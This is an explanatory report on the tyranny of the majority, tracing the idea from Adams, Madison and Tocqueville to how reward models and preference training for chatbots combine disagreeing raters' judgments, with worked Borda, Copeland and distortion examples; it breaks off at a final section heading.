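# Tyranny of the majority, from classical political thought to AI trained on human preferences

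## What is the tyranny of the majority, and how does an AI learn from human preferences?

The tyranny of the majority is the domination of a minority by a majority, which goes beyond simply outvoting it. Political writers have argued about it since the 1780s, mostly in relation to constitutions, courts and free speech. It has recently come up in AI research too, because of how companies train chatbots. They ask many people which of two answers is better, pool the replies, and adjust the chatbot towards the answers that people tend to pick. People often disagree, so the chatbot will suit some of them better than others. Whether "tyranny" is a fair word for this depends on what the writers who first used it meant, and on how the training handles disagreement.

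### Where the phrase comes from

John Adams, later the second US president, used the phrase "tyranny of the majority" almost fifty years before Alexis de Tocqueville, who is often credited with it because he made it a section heading in *Democracy in America* (1835). The political theorist Tamás Nyirkos traces the exact phrase to Adams's *Defence of the Constitutions* and notes that it appears nowhere in the *Federalist Papers*, the essays that James Madison and two allies wrote in support of the new US Constitution. The phrase is in the third volume of the *Defence*. Adams told Cotton Tufts to expect that volume on 23 January 1788 (*John Adams to Cotton Tufts*), so the phrase dates from that month or earlier.

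According to the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Papers of John Adams, volume 19*, the third volume of Adams's work answered Marchamont Nedham, an English journalist who had published a defence of free states in 1656. Adams read Nedham as wanting to put all power in one elected assembly. He objected that such an assembly would split into a majority and a minority at its first vote. Members of the majority would then answer only to their own voters, who would share in the spoils and gladly re-elect them. The minority could protect itself only with a veto. But a minority may be forty-nine members in a hundred or a single one, so every member would need a veto, and Adams thought that this arrangement had ruined Poland. To protect the minority, which was in good part the rich, he preferred to divide power between two chambers and an executive able to block both.

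Madison had expressed the same fear in different words a few weeks earlier. *Federalist* 10, from November 1787, is about what he called "faction", a group, majority or minority, whose shared aim is adverse to others' rights or the common good. Voters can defeat a faction at the polls only if it is a minority. Democracy Web's *Majority Rule, Minority Rights* quotes his related argument in *Federalist* 51 (1788) that a republic must "guard one part of the society against the injustice of the other part". Madison hoped that a large and varied country would make oppressive majorities hard to assemble.

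Tocqueville feared a majority that controlled every office a victim might appeal to and could make people afraid to voice their opinions. John Stuart Mill adopted the phrase "tyranny of the majority" in *On Liberty* (1859). He feared that custom and public opinion could make everyone conform, even without government action, until views that might have been right, or at least useful, were no longer heard.

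### Three forms, and the difference between losing and being dominated

The phrase covers at least three different things. In *formal domination*, the case that worried Adams and Madison, the majority prevails through the decision rule itself. For example, suppose twelve households vote on what to do with a shared courtyard. Nine own cars, and the other three want a garden. The three lose the vote on the paving, then on the parking bays, then on the width of the gate.

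*Conformity pressure* leads people to hide or change their views because they fear the majority's disapproval, even when there is no vote. For example, a new employee who dislikes a plan may say it looks fine after hearing six colleagues praise it.

*Erasure* occurs when a minority view stops appearing, which can happen without anyone voting it down or being afraid to express it. For example, a town library might restock each year according to what people borrowed most, while only forty residents read poetry in a language that nobody else in town speaks. After some years, the library no longer stocks that poetry, even though no librarian decided to remove it.

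The forms can reinforce one another. For example, an employee who keeps quiet in the meeting makes the majority look larger at the vote.

People who lose a vote are dominated to the extent that they lose repeatedly, their losses affect serious interests, and they have no recourse. Not every lost vote is an injury. Someone has to lose if a group is to decide anything, so treating every loser as a victim would mean condemning all collective choice.

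Repeated losses matter because they weaken the losers' reason to accept majority rule. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a paper on the people who rate AI answers, notes that many think a majority decision gives even those who disagree a reason to comply, particularly when they may win other votes. The garden households never win. They are a persistent minority, a group that loses on nearly every question because the same division keeps coming back.

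A ramp for a neighbour in a wheelchair is a serious interest, unlike the colour of the courtyard gate. Seriousness is the hardest of the marks to check from outside, because people can overstate how much they mind and a show of hands doesn't record how strongly they feel.

Tocqueville gave the classic account of how a person wronged by the majority can lack recourse. The public force is the majority under arms, the jury is the majority hearing cases, and in some states the majority also elects the judges. Tocqueville did not think Americans of his day often suffered tyranny, but he complained that they had "no sure barrier against it". A minority can therefore lack recourse well before anyone has wronged it, so checking for recourse means examining a system's design as well as its results.

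The marks usually build up over time, but a single vote can produce all of them at once if it takes away the losers' right to vote.

### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model, the kind of AI behind a chatbot, first learns to predict the next words in an enormous body of text. After this stage, called pre-training, it can produce almost any sort of writing, including the kinds of abuse and falsehood found in its training text. Developers then want to steer it towards good answers. Nobody can write down in full what a good answer is, but people are much better at recognising one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is why models learn from human judgments instead of explicit rules. This report uses "preference training" as the general term for adjusting a model towards answers that raters prefer. The best-known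 version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Learning from human preferences starts with a prompt, such as a user asking how to tell a friend that the friend's business idea is bad. The model writes two answers, one recommending that the user say so plainly and the other recommending gentle questions until the friend sees the problem. A rater, usually a paid worker, marks the better one. Sometimes raters rank a longer list, which the developer then breaks into pairs (four ranked answers make six pairs). Raters can choose only among the answers they are shown, so if the best advice is to say nothing and the model never wrote that, no rater can pick it.

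Developers make several decisions at this point that are not visible in the finished product. Coyne discusses whom to recruit, how to word the question, how to check the work, and what to do when raters disagree about the same pair. These choices imply different views of the rater's role. A company that tests raters against its own answer key treats them as deputies who should choose as the company would. A company that recruits a representative sample of the public and accepts its decisions treats the raters more like a small legislature, and the idea of a majority fits this second role much better.

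The developer cannot ask people about every answer the model might ever give, so the next step is to train a second model to predict their judgments. This is the reward model. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward, and a higher number means that raters are likelier to approve. To get from comparisons to numbers, most developers use the Bradley–Terry formula, which resembles the way chess federations rate players from wins and losses:

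P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. The probability depends only on the difference between them, so adding ten to both leaves it unchanged. Equal rewards give a probability of one half.

Now suppose that 100 raters compare A with B and 60 of them pick A. Call the gap d. Training looks for the value of d that makes the recorded choices least surprising, where the surprise of each choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave it. The total comes to

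60 · ln(1 + exp(−d)) + 40 · ln(1 + exp(d))

and it is smallest where the formula's probability equals the observed share, 0.6. Then exp(d) = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and d = ln 1.5, about 0.405. Other values do worse. At d = 0, which would mean that the raters have no leaning, the total surprise is 69.3, against 67.3 at the best value. At d = 2 it is 92.7, because a gap that wide makes the 40 people who picked B very hard to explain. So at this stage the minority still has some weight. Its 40 votes hold the gap down to 0.405, where a 90/10 split would have pushed it to about 2.2.

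The reward gap doesn't show why raters split. A hundred unsure people who would each pick A six times in ten produce a gap of 0.405, and so do 60 people who always want plain speaking and 40 who always want tact. The usual reading, as Halpern and colleagues describe it, treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. That is harmless when raters are checking whether a sum is right. But there may be no common truth about how to answer the friend with the bad business idea, in which case the reward model settles a disagreement while appearing to measure something the raters share.

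It also has to generalize far beyond its evidence. Halpern and colleagues list three ways it does this: from the answers raters saw to answers they did not see, from the prompts in the collection to new prompts, and from a small group of raters to a wider population of users.

In the last step the developer trains the language model to produce answers that earn a high reward, with a penalty for drifting away from the model as it was before. The penalty is there for good reason, since the reward model is least reliable on text unlike anything the raters judged. In the ideal case, where the optimisation works perfectly, the outcome has a simple form:

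new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and β sets how strongly training favors high-reward answers. A large β means a weak penalty. The formula keeps the old probability, so an answer the earlier model hardly ever gave will remain rare unless its reward is high.

If the old model in the 60/40 case gave only the answers A and B, and gave them equally often, the odds of A against B in the new model are 1.5 to the power β. With β = 1, the new model answers A 60% of the time, which matches the raters exactly. With β = 5 it answers A about 88% of the time, and with β = 10 about 98%, although the raters and the reward gap are the same. Halpern and colleagues warn in general terms that strong optimisation can magnify small errors from the reward stage, and here it also magnifies a modest majority. Choosing a high β makes the answer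 preferred by the 40% nearly disappear, even though nobody decided that it should.

### Variants without a reward model or with AI judges

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, removes the separate reward model. It rearranges the last formula to calculate the rewards from the ideal new model. Up to a constant that cancels, an answer's reward equals 1/β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the new model and its probability under the old one. DPO puts that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the rewards and adjusts the language model on the comparisons directly. This is simpler to run, but it matters less for the tyranny of the majority than one might expect, because the same raters make the same comparisons. Coyne therefore applies nearly all of the same analysis to both methods.

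Another family of methods replaces many of the human judgments. In Constitutional AI, which the company Anthropic introduced in 2022, the developer writes a list of principles, the "constitution", and an AI judge compares candidate answers by those principles. This partly avoids counting people's preferences, but Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution is also the product of combining people's views about which principles belong in it, and that someone still has to use discretion where the principles conflict. The disagreement is then about principles rather than individual answers, and it involves a much smaller group of people.

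### How far leading models still rely on human judgments

Writing in mid-2026, Coyne calls RLHF the dominant method of its kind and says that DPO and its relatives are growing in popularity. Anthropic's own account of its Claude models is more mixed. In the June 2026 system card (a technical report published with a release) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says the later training stages aim to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in Claude's constitution. It also says it still uses crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

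Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 5, also lists preference data for text and images, used during reinforcement learning. Anthropic may also train on a conversation when a user presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. These users are self-selected and were not recruited to represent anyone else.

It is harder to say how much preference data influences the model. In its summary, Anthropic does not give the share of training data that consists of preferences, or state whether people or AI judges expressed them. It also reports training on synthetic data from language models, so some of the preferences could be AI-generated. The system card's mention of crowd workers is better evidence that Anthropic still uses human comparisons. Other laboratories may use quite different mixes of data.

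In Claude's case, the majority preference among raters is one of several influences. If most raters preferred an answer that the constitution rules out, their preference would presumably not prevail. Their comparisons have more influence where the constitution leaves a question open, as it probably does with many questions of tone and emphasis, such as how bluntly to criticize a friend's business plan.

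## Is training on pooled preferences a form of majority rule?

Training on pooled preferences is a form of majority rule when raters choose between only two candidate answers, because the answer that more of them prefer gets the higher reward. With three or more candidates, the usual method can give the top reward to an answer that would lose a straight vote against one of the others. Developers fit the reward as a statistical estimate and don't intend it as a voting rule. But as Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice for AI Alignment*, fitting one reward to people who disagree is a way of combining their preferences, and a rather opaque one. The rule that the method follows can be identified using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups can turn many preferences into one decision.

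With more than two options, it is not obvious what following the majority means. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options. A majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A, so whichever option wins, there is another that most voters prefer. Three well-known voting rules produce three different winners from these ballots. A developer who wants to respect the majority therefore still has to choose a rule, and most end up with one by default.

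### The usual method follows Borda's rule

The Borda rule, proposed by Jean-Charles de Borda in the eighteenth century, ranks options by how often voters prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern and colleagues set out a theorem that connects this rule to reward models. If a developer knows what share of raters prefers each answer in every possible pair, and the reward model can give each answer any score, then the rewards that best fit the Bradley–Terry formula rank the answers exactly by their Borda scores. Ernst Zermelo published the central equation in 1929, in a paper on scoring tournaments, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell later restated the result for RLHF. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that it also holds for DPO.

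Suppose 55 of 100 raters rank answer A over B over C, and the other 45 rank B over C over A. Then 55% prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C. If we score each answer by adding its shares from its two comparisons, B gets 0.45 + 1.00 = 1.45, A gets 1.10 and C gets 0.45, so B wins even though 55 of the 100 raters prefer A.

The best-fitting rewards are about 1.52 for B, 0.99 for A and 0 for C. They describe the individual comparisons badly:

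| Comparison | Actual share of raters | Share the rewards predict |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

No three numbers could match every row, but the errors cancel for each answer. The rewards give B predicted win rates of 0.63 against A and 0.82 against C, which again add up to 1.45. The same check works for A and C.

Raising answer B's reward slightly improves the fit wherever raters choose B more often than the formula predicts and worsens it wherever they choose B less often. At the best fit these effects balance, because otherwise a further change would still help. So each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate, which is its Borda score. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a higher reward also means a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so ranking the answers by reward gives the same order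 as ranking them by Borda score.

B wins because nobody ranks it last. A is the first choice of 55 raters and the last choice of the other 45, so any complaint would come from the majority, whose first choice lost.

The 45 shouldn't rely on this protection, though. B wins only because C is among the candidates and every rater likes C less than B. Without C, A beats B 55 to 45. Even with C included, if the developer draws A and B equally often, B wins when C makes up more than a tenth of the draws, and A wins when it makes up less. Recruiting more raters wouldn't remove this effect, because the shares in the example are already exact. In a similar case from Shirali and colleagues, with two equally large groups of raters, raising one answer's share of the sample from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two answers ranks higher. Whoever generates the candidate answers therefore has some of a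 committee chair's power to set the agenda, probably without knowing it.

### Why the winner can be bland

Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no group of raters strongly objects to. They also repeat the classic criticism that the Borda rule favours bland options over distinctive ones.

Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with three equally large groups of raters who value summaries of different lengths. The first group values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second swaps the values for long and short, and the third values the medium summary at 1 and the other two at 0. The long and short summaries each average 1.33 and the medium one averages 1, yet the medium one has the highest Borda score.

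A straight majority vote would also choose the medium summary. By the Bradley–Terry formula, it wins about 50.3% of the choices against each extreme, because two groups mildly prefer it and only one strongly prefers the extreme. So a bland winner is sometimes what the majority wants, if only mildly.

The pattern can also occur with real opinions. Shirali and colleagues took a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else favoured each reply. The Borda rule put "not too likely" first, although each group ranked it second or third. Averaging the groups' estimated rewards put "not at all likely" first. The researchers selected this question and inferred the rewards from a model, so the example doesn't show how common such cases are. They report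 similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys.

### Majority labels turn the rule into Copeland's

Some developers collect several judgments of each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent systems do this and treat disagreement among the judges as noise. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that the reward then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. This follows from the Borda result, because once each pair has a single label, an answer's share of wins against any other is either one or zero, so its Borda score is the number of contests it wins.

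In the example, A beats B and C, and B beats C, so A wins. The labels are the same as if all 100 raters had ranked A over B over C, so the training data doesn't show that 45 raters put A last.

Majority labelling doesn't change which of two answers wins, but it does change the reward gap between them. In the 60/40 split from the previous section, the 40 dissenting votes held the gap down to 0.405. After relabelling, the majority's answer wins every time in the data, so a wider gap always fits better, and the gap grows until some other limit on training stops it. A majority of 51 votes out of 100 then has the same effect as a unanimous vote. Of the common ways to train on preferences, majority labelling comes closest to formal domination.

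### How comparisons hide strength of feeling

Neither rule can weigh how much people care, because a comparison records only which answer a rater chose. Suppose a plain answer is worth 2 to everyone, while a bold one is worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the other half. Half will choose the bold answer and half the plain one. The split would be the same if both answers were worth 2 to everyone and people picked at random. With one comparison per rater, a developer can't tell whether raters disagree about the bold answer or are indifferent between the two.

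This matters to a developer who cares about more than the average. Both answers are worth 2 on average, but someone who wants nobody to do badly should choose the plain one. Halpern and colleagues mention one way to express this aim, Nash welfare, which multiplies people's values instead of adding them. For one rater from each half, the plain answer scores 2 × 2 = 4 and the bold one scores 3 × 1 = 3. A developer who has only anonymous single comparisons can't tell from them which answer to choose.

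Real raters are not perfectly consistent, and their inconsistency gives a little information about how strongly they feel. Someone who barely prefers one answer will sometimes pick the other, while someone with a strong preference rarely will. But once a preference is strong, making it stronger hardly changes the votes. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater who values one answer 1 point more than another has a 73% chance of choosing it. A gap of 4 points raises that to 98%, and a gap of 8 to 99.97%. A rater with a gap of 8 cares twice as much as one with a gap of 4 but votes almost identically.

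Two comparisons from each rater would reveal much more than one. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) describes each rater by a list of weights on an answer's features, with the weighted sum giving the answer's value to that rater. It assumes that developers can ask about any combination of features. One comparison per rater is then enough to find the average weights, and so the answer with the highest average value, but not how much raters differ. For example, if half the raters hold one list of weights and the other half hold the same list with every sign reversed, every comparison splits 50/50, whatever the weights are.

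Asking each rater two questions and keeping the replies together reveals the two camps, because people who agree on the first question also tend to agree on the second. Ge and colleagues proved that two linked comparisons per rater are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences. A single graded comparison, in which raters report whether they strongly prefer one answer, is also enough.

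Developers would have to start recording which rater made which choice, since Ge and colleagues note that preference datasets typically don't keep this information. The proof also assumes that everyone's weights have the same overall size, so the method can reveal opposing camps but not whether one camp cares more than the other about everything.

### How much value can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best average value a model could have given its users to the average value the trained model gives them. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and 2 means that users get only half the possible value in the worst case.

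In their model, an answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and raters choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with a setting, here called η, for how reliably their choices follow their values. They proved that if each rater gives one comparison and there are many candidate answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) · (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η))

For large η this is roughly η/2. The Borda rule's distortion never exceeds the square of this expression, and for large η its worst case is at least about η.

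| η | How often a rater picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The bounds get worse as raters become more reliable, because a perfectly reliable rater picks the preferred answer every time, however slight the preference. The votes then contain no information about how strong the preference is.

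The proof of the lower limit uses a small minority with a lot at stake. In the example, η is 5, and 2.5% of users value one answer at 1 while the rest value it at 0. The majority values every other answer at 0.01, and the minority values those answers at 0. The minority almost always votes for its preferred answer, while the majority votes against it only slightly more often than chance. These effects cancel, and every comparison comes out 50/50. The minority's answer is worth about two and a half times as much on average as any other, but the votes don't distinguish it, so a developer with many candidates would have to guess. This is a mathematical form of the previous section's difficulty that counting votes doesn't show which losses are serious.

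Nash learning from human feedback does reach the lower limit. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average in head-to-head votes. In the 55/45 example it would always give answer A, because A wins both of its contests. So the method with the best guarantee for average value is more majoritarian than Borda. Low distortion does not protect a minority, since the average can be high while the same people lose every time.

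Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested the effect on groups using people's ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28. A method that used people's group memberships to serve groups differently reduced this to 1.08. The losses were modest in this case, but rating four coffees is very different from judging a chatbot's answers.

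Gölz and colleagues found that distortion can be much worse, growing exponentially with η, in RLHF as developers actually run it, with a penalty for drifting from the earlier model. In their example, raters mostly compare two answers with a third that the earlier model almost never gives. The rewards then fit those comparisons well but fit comparisons between the first two answers badly. Because the penalty keeps the model from moving to the third answer, it has to choose between the two whose rewards are least accurate, and it ends up favouring the one that only a tiny minority prefers.

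Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this exponential growth comes from a mismatch between the answers raters see and the answers the earlier model gives. They studied a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards. Without a mismatch, its distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. With one, the loss in a typical case grows with the logarithm of the mismatch, so an answer that is a hundred times too common in the data adds a factor of about 4.6 rather than 100. It seems fair to treat the exponential result as a warning about how developers collect comparisons, since it doesn't follow from disagreement alone.

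### When a unanimous preference loses

The Borda theorem assumes that the reward model can give each answer any reward, independently of the others. A real reward model has to score answers that were not in its training data, so it calculates rewards from features of the text, and changing one reward changes others. Halpern and colleagues report a 2024 theorem by Ge and others about the simplest such model, in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. The theorem shows that, for a broad class of fitting methods that includes Bradley–Terry, the model can learn a higher reward for one answer even when every rater prefers the other.

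A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the reward depends only on an answer's length and the number of sources it cites. Of 100 raters, 75 like longer answers and 25 like shorter ones. All 100 like sources, enough to break a tie but not enough to outweigh length. They compare every pair of these four answers:

| Answer | Length | Sources | Best-fitting reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 words | 0 | 0.51 |
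| Q | 100 words | 1 | 0.44 |
| R | 200 words | 0 | 1.01 |
| S | 500 words | 10 | 1.86 |

Everyone prefers Q to P, since Q is the same length and cites a source, but P gets the higher reward. Three quarters of raters prefer R to P for an extra 100 words, and the same three quarters prefer S to P for an extra 400. If length alone set the reward, the formula would predict a much larger majority for S. Because S cites a source, the best fit corrects for this by giving sources a small negative weight. That weight also puts Q's reward below P's, so a model trained on these rewards would learn to avoid citing sources, even though every rater wanted them.

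Large reward models learn their own features and are far more flexible than this one, and raters rarely agree completely. But Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy showed the failure also occurs in richer kinds of reward model, so flexibility alone may not remove it. This reversal isn't tyranny by anyone, since no rater gets what they want.

### The case that RLHF does follow majorities

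Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works well in practice when earlier results showed that it can fail to pick the *Condorcet winner*, an answer that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. A in the 55/45 example is a Condorcet winner. They argue that the failures depend on data that developers rarely collect.

Getting a second opinion on every pair of answers would double the cost, so suppose exactly one rater judges each pair. Different raters may judge different pairs, and their choices may form a cycle. Borda counts the votes an answer wins and Copeland counts the pairs it wins, so with one vote per pair they give the same result. If one answer beats every other (a Condorcet winner), it gets the highest reward. If the labels form a consistent ranking, the rewards reproduce it.

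The proof is sound, but each "majority" in it consists of one person. Under the assumption, if a different randomly chosen rater judges each of the three pairs in the 55/45 example, B beats both other answers 45% of the time, while A, the raters' true majority favourite, does so only about 30% of the time. In the remaining 25% of cases, the labels form a cycle and the three answers tie. If one rater judges all three pairs, A wins 55% of the time and B 45%, which is the same as picking a rater at random and using their first choice.

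The lottery may also average out, because a reward model applies what it learns from one prompt to similar ones. If thousands of prompts raise much the same issue and a different rater judges each, the model in effect pools their votes again, and the result should move back towards the Borda order.

Xiao and colleagues themselves call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental" and recommend majority labels if developers start to collect several judgments per pair. There is also a simpler possible explanation for RLHF's success than their result. Halpern and colleagues note that these methods have succeeded on tasks where raters mostly agree, and almost any voting rule would work on such tasks.

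### Where each description fits

"Majority rule" is an accurate description when a question has only two answers, such as whether to help with a borderline request or refuse. Raters who are outvoted on most such questions are a persistent minority in the ordinary political sense. The description also fits training on majority labels with any number of candidate answers, provided that one of them beats each of the others.

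"Bland compromise" is a better description for open-ended requests, where raters see many different candidate responses and the developer keeps their split votes. Requests for help breaking bad news or summarising a dispute are probably like this. People with distinctive tastes tend to lose here even if they are the majority, and a minority does well if its favourite is most other people's second choice.

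Both descriptions take the pool of raters as given. If the developer had recruited 45 people of the first kind and 55 of the second, B would have won under either rule.

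## Does a larger and more varied pool of raters prevent domination, as Madison argued?

A larger and more varied pool of raters shows more accurately what the public prefers, but it does little for people whose preferences most of the public doesn't share. James Madison expected size and variety to do much more in politics, but part of his argument depends on majorities having to organise before they can oppress anyone, and raters never have to organise.

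### The argument of *Federalist* 10

In *The Federalist 10*, Madison defined a faction as a group whose shared aim threatens other people's rights or the common good. Size or self-interest alone didn't make a group a faction. Later critics, including the political scientist Robert Dahl, complained that this definition leaves open which rights count.

Madison thought the causes of faction would persist in any free society. Abolishing liberty would remove them, but he compared that to abolishing air because fire needs it. Giving everyone the same opinions and interests would also remove them, but he thought this impossible because people reason imperfectly, favour themselves, and have different abilities, which earn them different amounts and kinds of property. He considered unequal property the most common and durable source of faction, but thought people also divide over religion and rival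 leaders, and over trivial differences when they have no serious ones.

Legislation makes these divisions dangerous because legislators are parties to the cases they decide. When a legislature sets the rules on private debts, creditors and debtors judge their own case, and the larger side can be expected to win. The temptation is greatest with taxes, since the majority saves every shilling it makes the minority pay. Wise statesmen might balance the competing interests, but Madison warned that they "will not always be at the helm".

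If the causes of faction are permanent, the only remedy is to control its effects. A minority faction can obstruct the government and disturb the peace, but the majority can defeat it in a regular vote. No such check exists on a majority faction, so something must either prevent a majority from sharing a hostile aim at the same time or keep it from acting on that aim. Madison didn't rely on conscience or religion for this, because he thought they grew weaker as more people joined in.

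Madison concluded that a small democracy whose citizens meet in person has no cure for faction, while a large republic has several protections. A greater variety of interests and religious sects makes it less likely that most people will share a motive for violating the rights of the rest. Even if they do, the country's size makes it harder for them to discover how many they are and to act together, and people who know their purpose is unjust will be wary of confiding in strangers.

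Madison argued that representation could improve the public's opinions by passing them through a chosen body of people with better judgment, but he admitted that schemers might win the election and then betray the voters. He thought a large republic lowered this risk because it has more good candidates for each seat and a large electorate is harder to corrupt. But he also warned that a representative with too many voters would know too little about local circumstances.

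In *Federalist* 51, Madison went further and predicted that a majority in such a varied country would seldom unite except for "justice and the general good". Carey (1995), in *Madison's Theory of the Republic*, finds this prediction startling because Madison also held that factions were inevitable.

### When variety protects a minority

The variety argument rests partly on probability. Suppose a country consists of groups of equal size that decide independently, and each has a 0.3 chance of being hostile to some minority. With three groups, the chance that exactly two are hostile is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.189, and the chance that all three are is 0.3³ = 0.027. The chance that a majority of the groups are hostile is therefore 0.216. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of groups, and for a 0.6 chance that each group is hostile.

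| Number of groups | Chance of a hostile majority if each group is hostile with probability 0.3 | The same, with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.648 |
| 5 | 0.163 | 0.683 |
| 11 | 0.078 | 0.753 |

As more groups are added, the share of groups hostile to a minority moves closer to its average. If that average is below half, a hostile majority becomes rare, which is the result Madison predicted. If it is above half, a hostile majority becomes nearly certain, so adding groups leaves the minority worse off.

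Independence matters just as much. If all the groups move together, the chance of a hostile majority stays at 0.3 however many there are. Suppose instead that half the time a common cause, such as a war scare, moves every group the same way, and the rest of the time they decide independently. With eleven groups, the chance of a hostile majority is then 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.078 = 0.189, and adding more groups cannot bring it below 0.15.

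Opponents of the Constitution saw variety as a reason against a large republic. As Carey explains, the accepted teaching was that a republic needed a small territory and a fairly uniform population. An opponent writing as "Brutus" made this case in New York in October 1787, a month before *Federalist* 10. Brutus argued that if citizens differed too much in their habits and interests, their representatives would be constantly at odds, and that a few representatives could never know the needs of such a large country.

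Brutus and Madison both expected variety to make joint action difficult. Brutus saw this as a defect, while Madison saw it as much of the benefit, because a legislature needs a majority to oppress anyone.

Preference training has no equivalent of this deadlock. A legislature that fails to agree leaves the law as it was, but when raters disagree, the reward model still scores every answer and the developer still trains the chatbot on those scores.

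### What changes when the voters are raters

Raters can outvote a minority without sharing any motive. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for comfort after a death, and a tenth of users would want the answer to mention prayer. Some raters reject the answer that mentions prayer because it is longer, some because they find it presumptuous, and others because they aren't religious. These people would have to discover a common cause to pass a law against prayer, but as raters they only have to click on the other answer, because the training algorithm adds up the clicks.

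Raters also have less reason to be hostile than Madison's taxpayers, because they don't save money by outvoting anyone. A majority of raters will therefore rarely be a faction in his sense. But a minority can lose just as regularly to people who are indifferent to it.

Variety still helps when raters divide along different lines on different questions, because the people who lose on one question will often win on another, and fewer of them become a persistent minority. But whether raters divide this way depends on the questions, and a developer can't bring it about just by recruiting more widely.

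A larger pool of raters provides almost none of the protection that Madison expected from size, because raters usually work alone and don't need to know how many others agree with them. A group that wants to rig the results does have to coordinate, however, and a larger pool makes that harder.

For honest raters, a larger pool mainly reduces the role of luck. Suppose 60% of the public prefers answer A to answer B, and the developer trains on the majority's choice. A single randomly chosen rater picks B 40% of the time. A majority of 11 raters picks B about 25% of the time, by the same calculation as in the last column of the table, and a majority of 101 about 2% of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem applies the same arithmetic to whether majorities are right. If the developer keeps the split votes instead, more raters only measure the 60/40 division more precisely, so the 40% gain nothing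 from a larger pool under either method.

### Who chooses the raters

Raters could still play the part of Madison's representatives, as a small body with better judgment than the public. Unlike representatives, though, raters are hired by a company rather than elected by the public.

The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors. They screened candidates partly on how often they agreed with the researchers in flagging sensitive text and ranking answers, aiming for about 75% agreement on each. They kept the team small to make communication easy. Even after this screening, the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

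Ouyang and colleagues openly described whose preferences the model learned. Contractors made the choices, but the researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and settled borderline cases in a chat room. Customers supplied most of the prompts, and many of those customers came from a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI's own employees. The researchers wrote that the contractors were "clearly not representative" of the people the model would affect.

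Later public datasets have drawn on much larger pools:

| Pool | Raters | Where they came from | Known skews |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | About 40 | Mostly the US and Southeast Asia | Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35 and nine in ten had a degree |
| Anthropic's public dataset (2022) | 115 | The US | 68% White; 28 people made most of the comparisons |
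| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 | Born in 75 countries | White, Western and educated; English speakers only |
| Community Alignment (2026) | 3,603 | The US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Highly educated; 69% of the Indian raters were men |

A pool of raters can be unrepresentative even when its designers try to balance it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team mostly at Meta tried to match the Community Alignment raters to each country's users of generative AI by age, gender, ethnicity and education. People over 55 struggled with the software and often needed help by video call. Every rater had to know some English because staff checked the work in English. Among the American raters, about 77% had finished a degree, and 33% placed themselves on the left compared with 17% on the right. The team recruited a second wave and selected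 a subset of 2,215 people, but could balance it only by age, gender and ethnicity.

It is much harder to find out who rates the answers of leading commercial models. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the public documents for six families of models. OpenAI published nothing further about its raters from GPT-4 onwards. Google said it considered diversity for "certain" data collection, but not whether this included preferences. Anthropic's later documents referred only to outside companies that manage the workers. So the pools in the table may not resemble those that rate the most widely used chatbots.

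A developer could also protect a minority by overruling the raters. Madison considered the political version, a power independent of society, in *Federalist* 51. Carey recounts that Madison called it a precarious security because such a power might side with the majority or turn against everyone. The same objection applies to a company that answers to neither the majority nor the minority.

### A direct test of the pool's make-up

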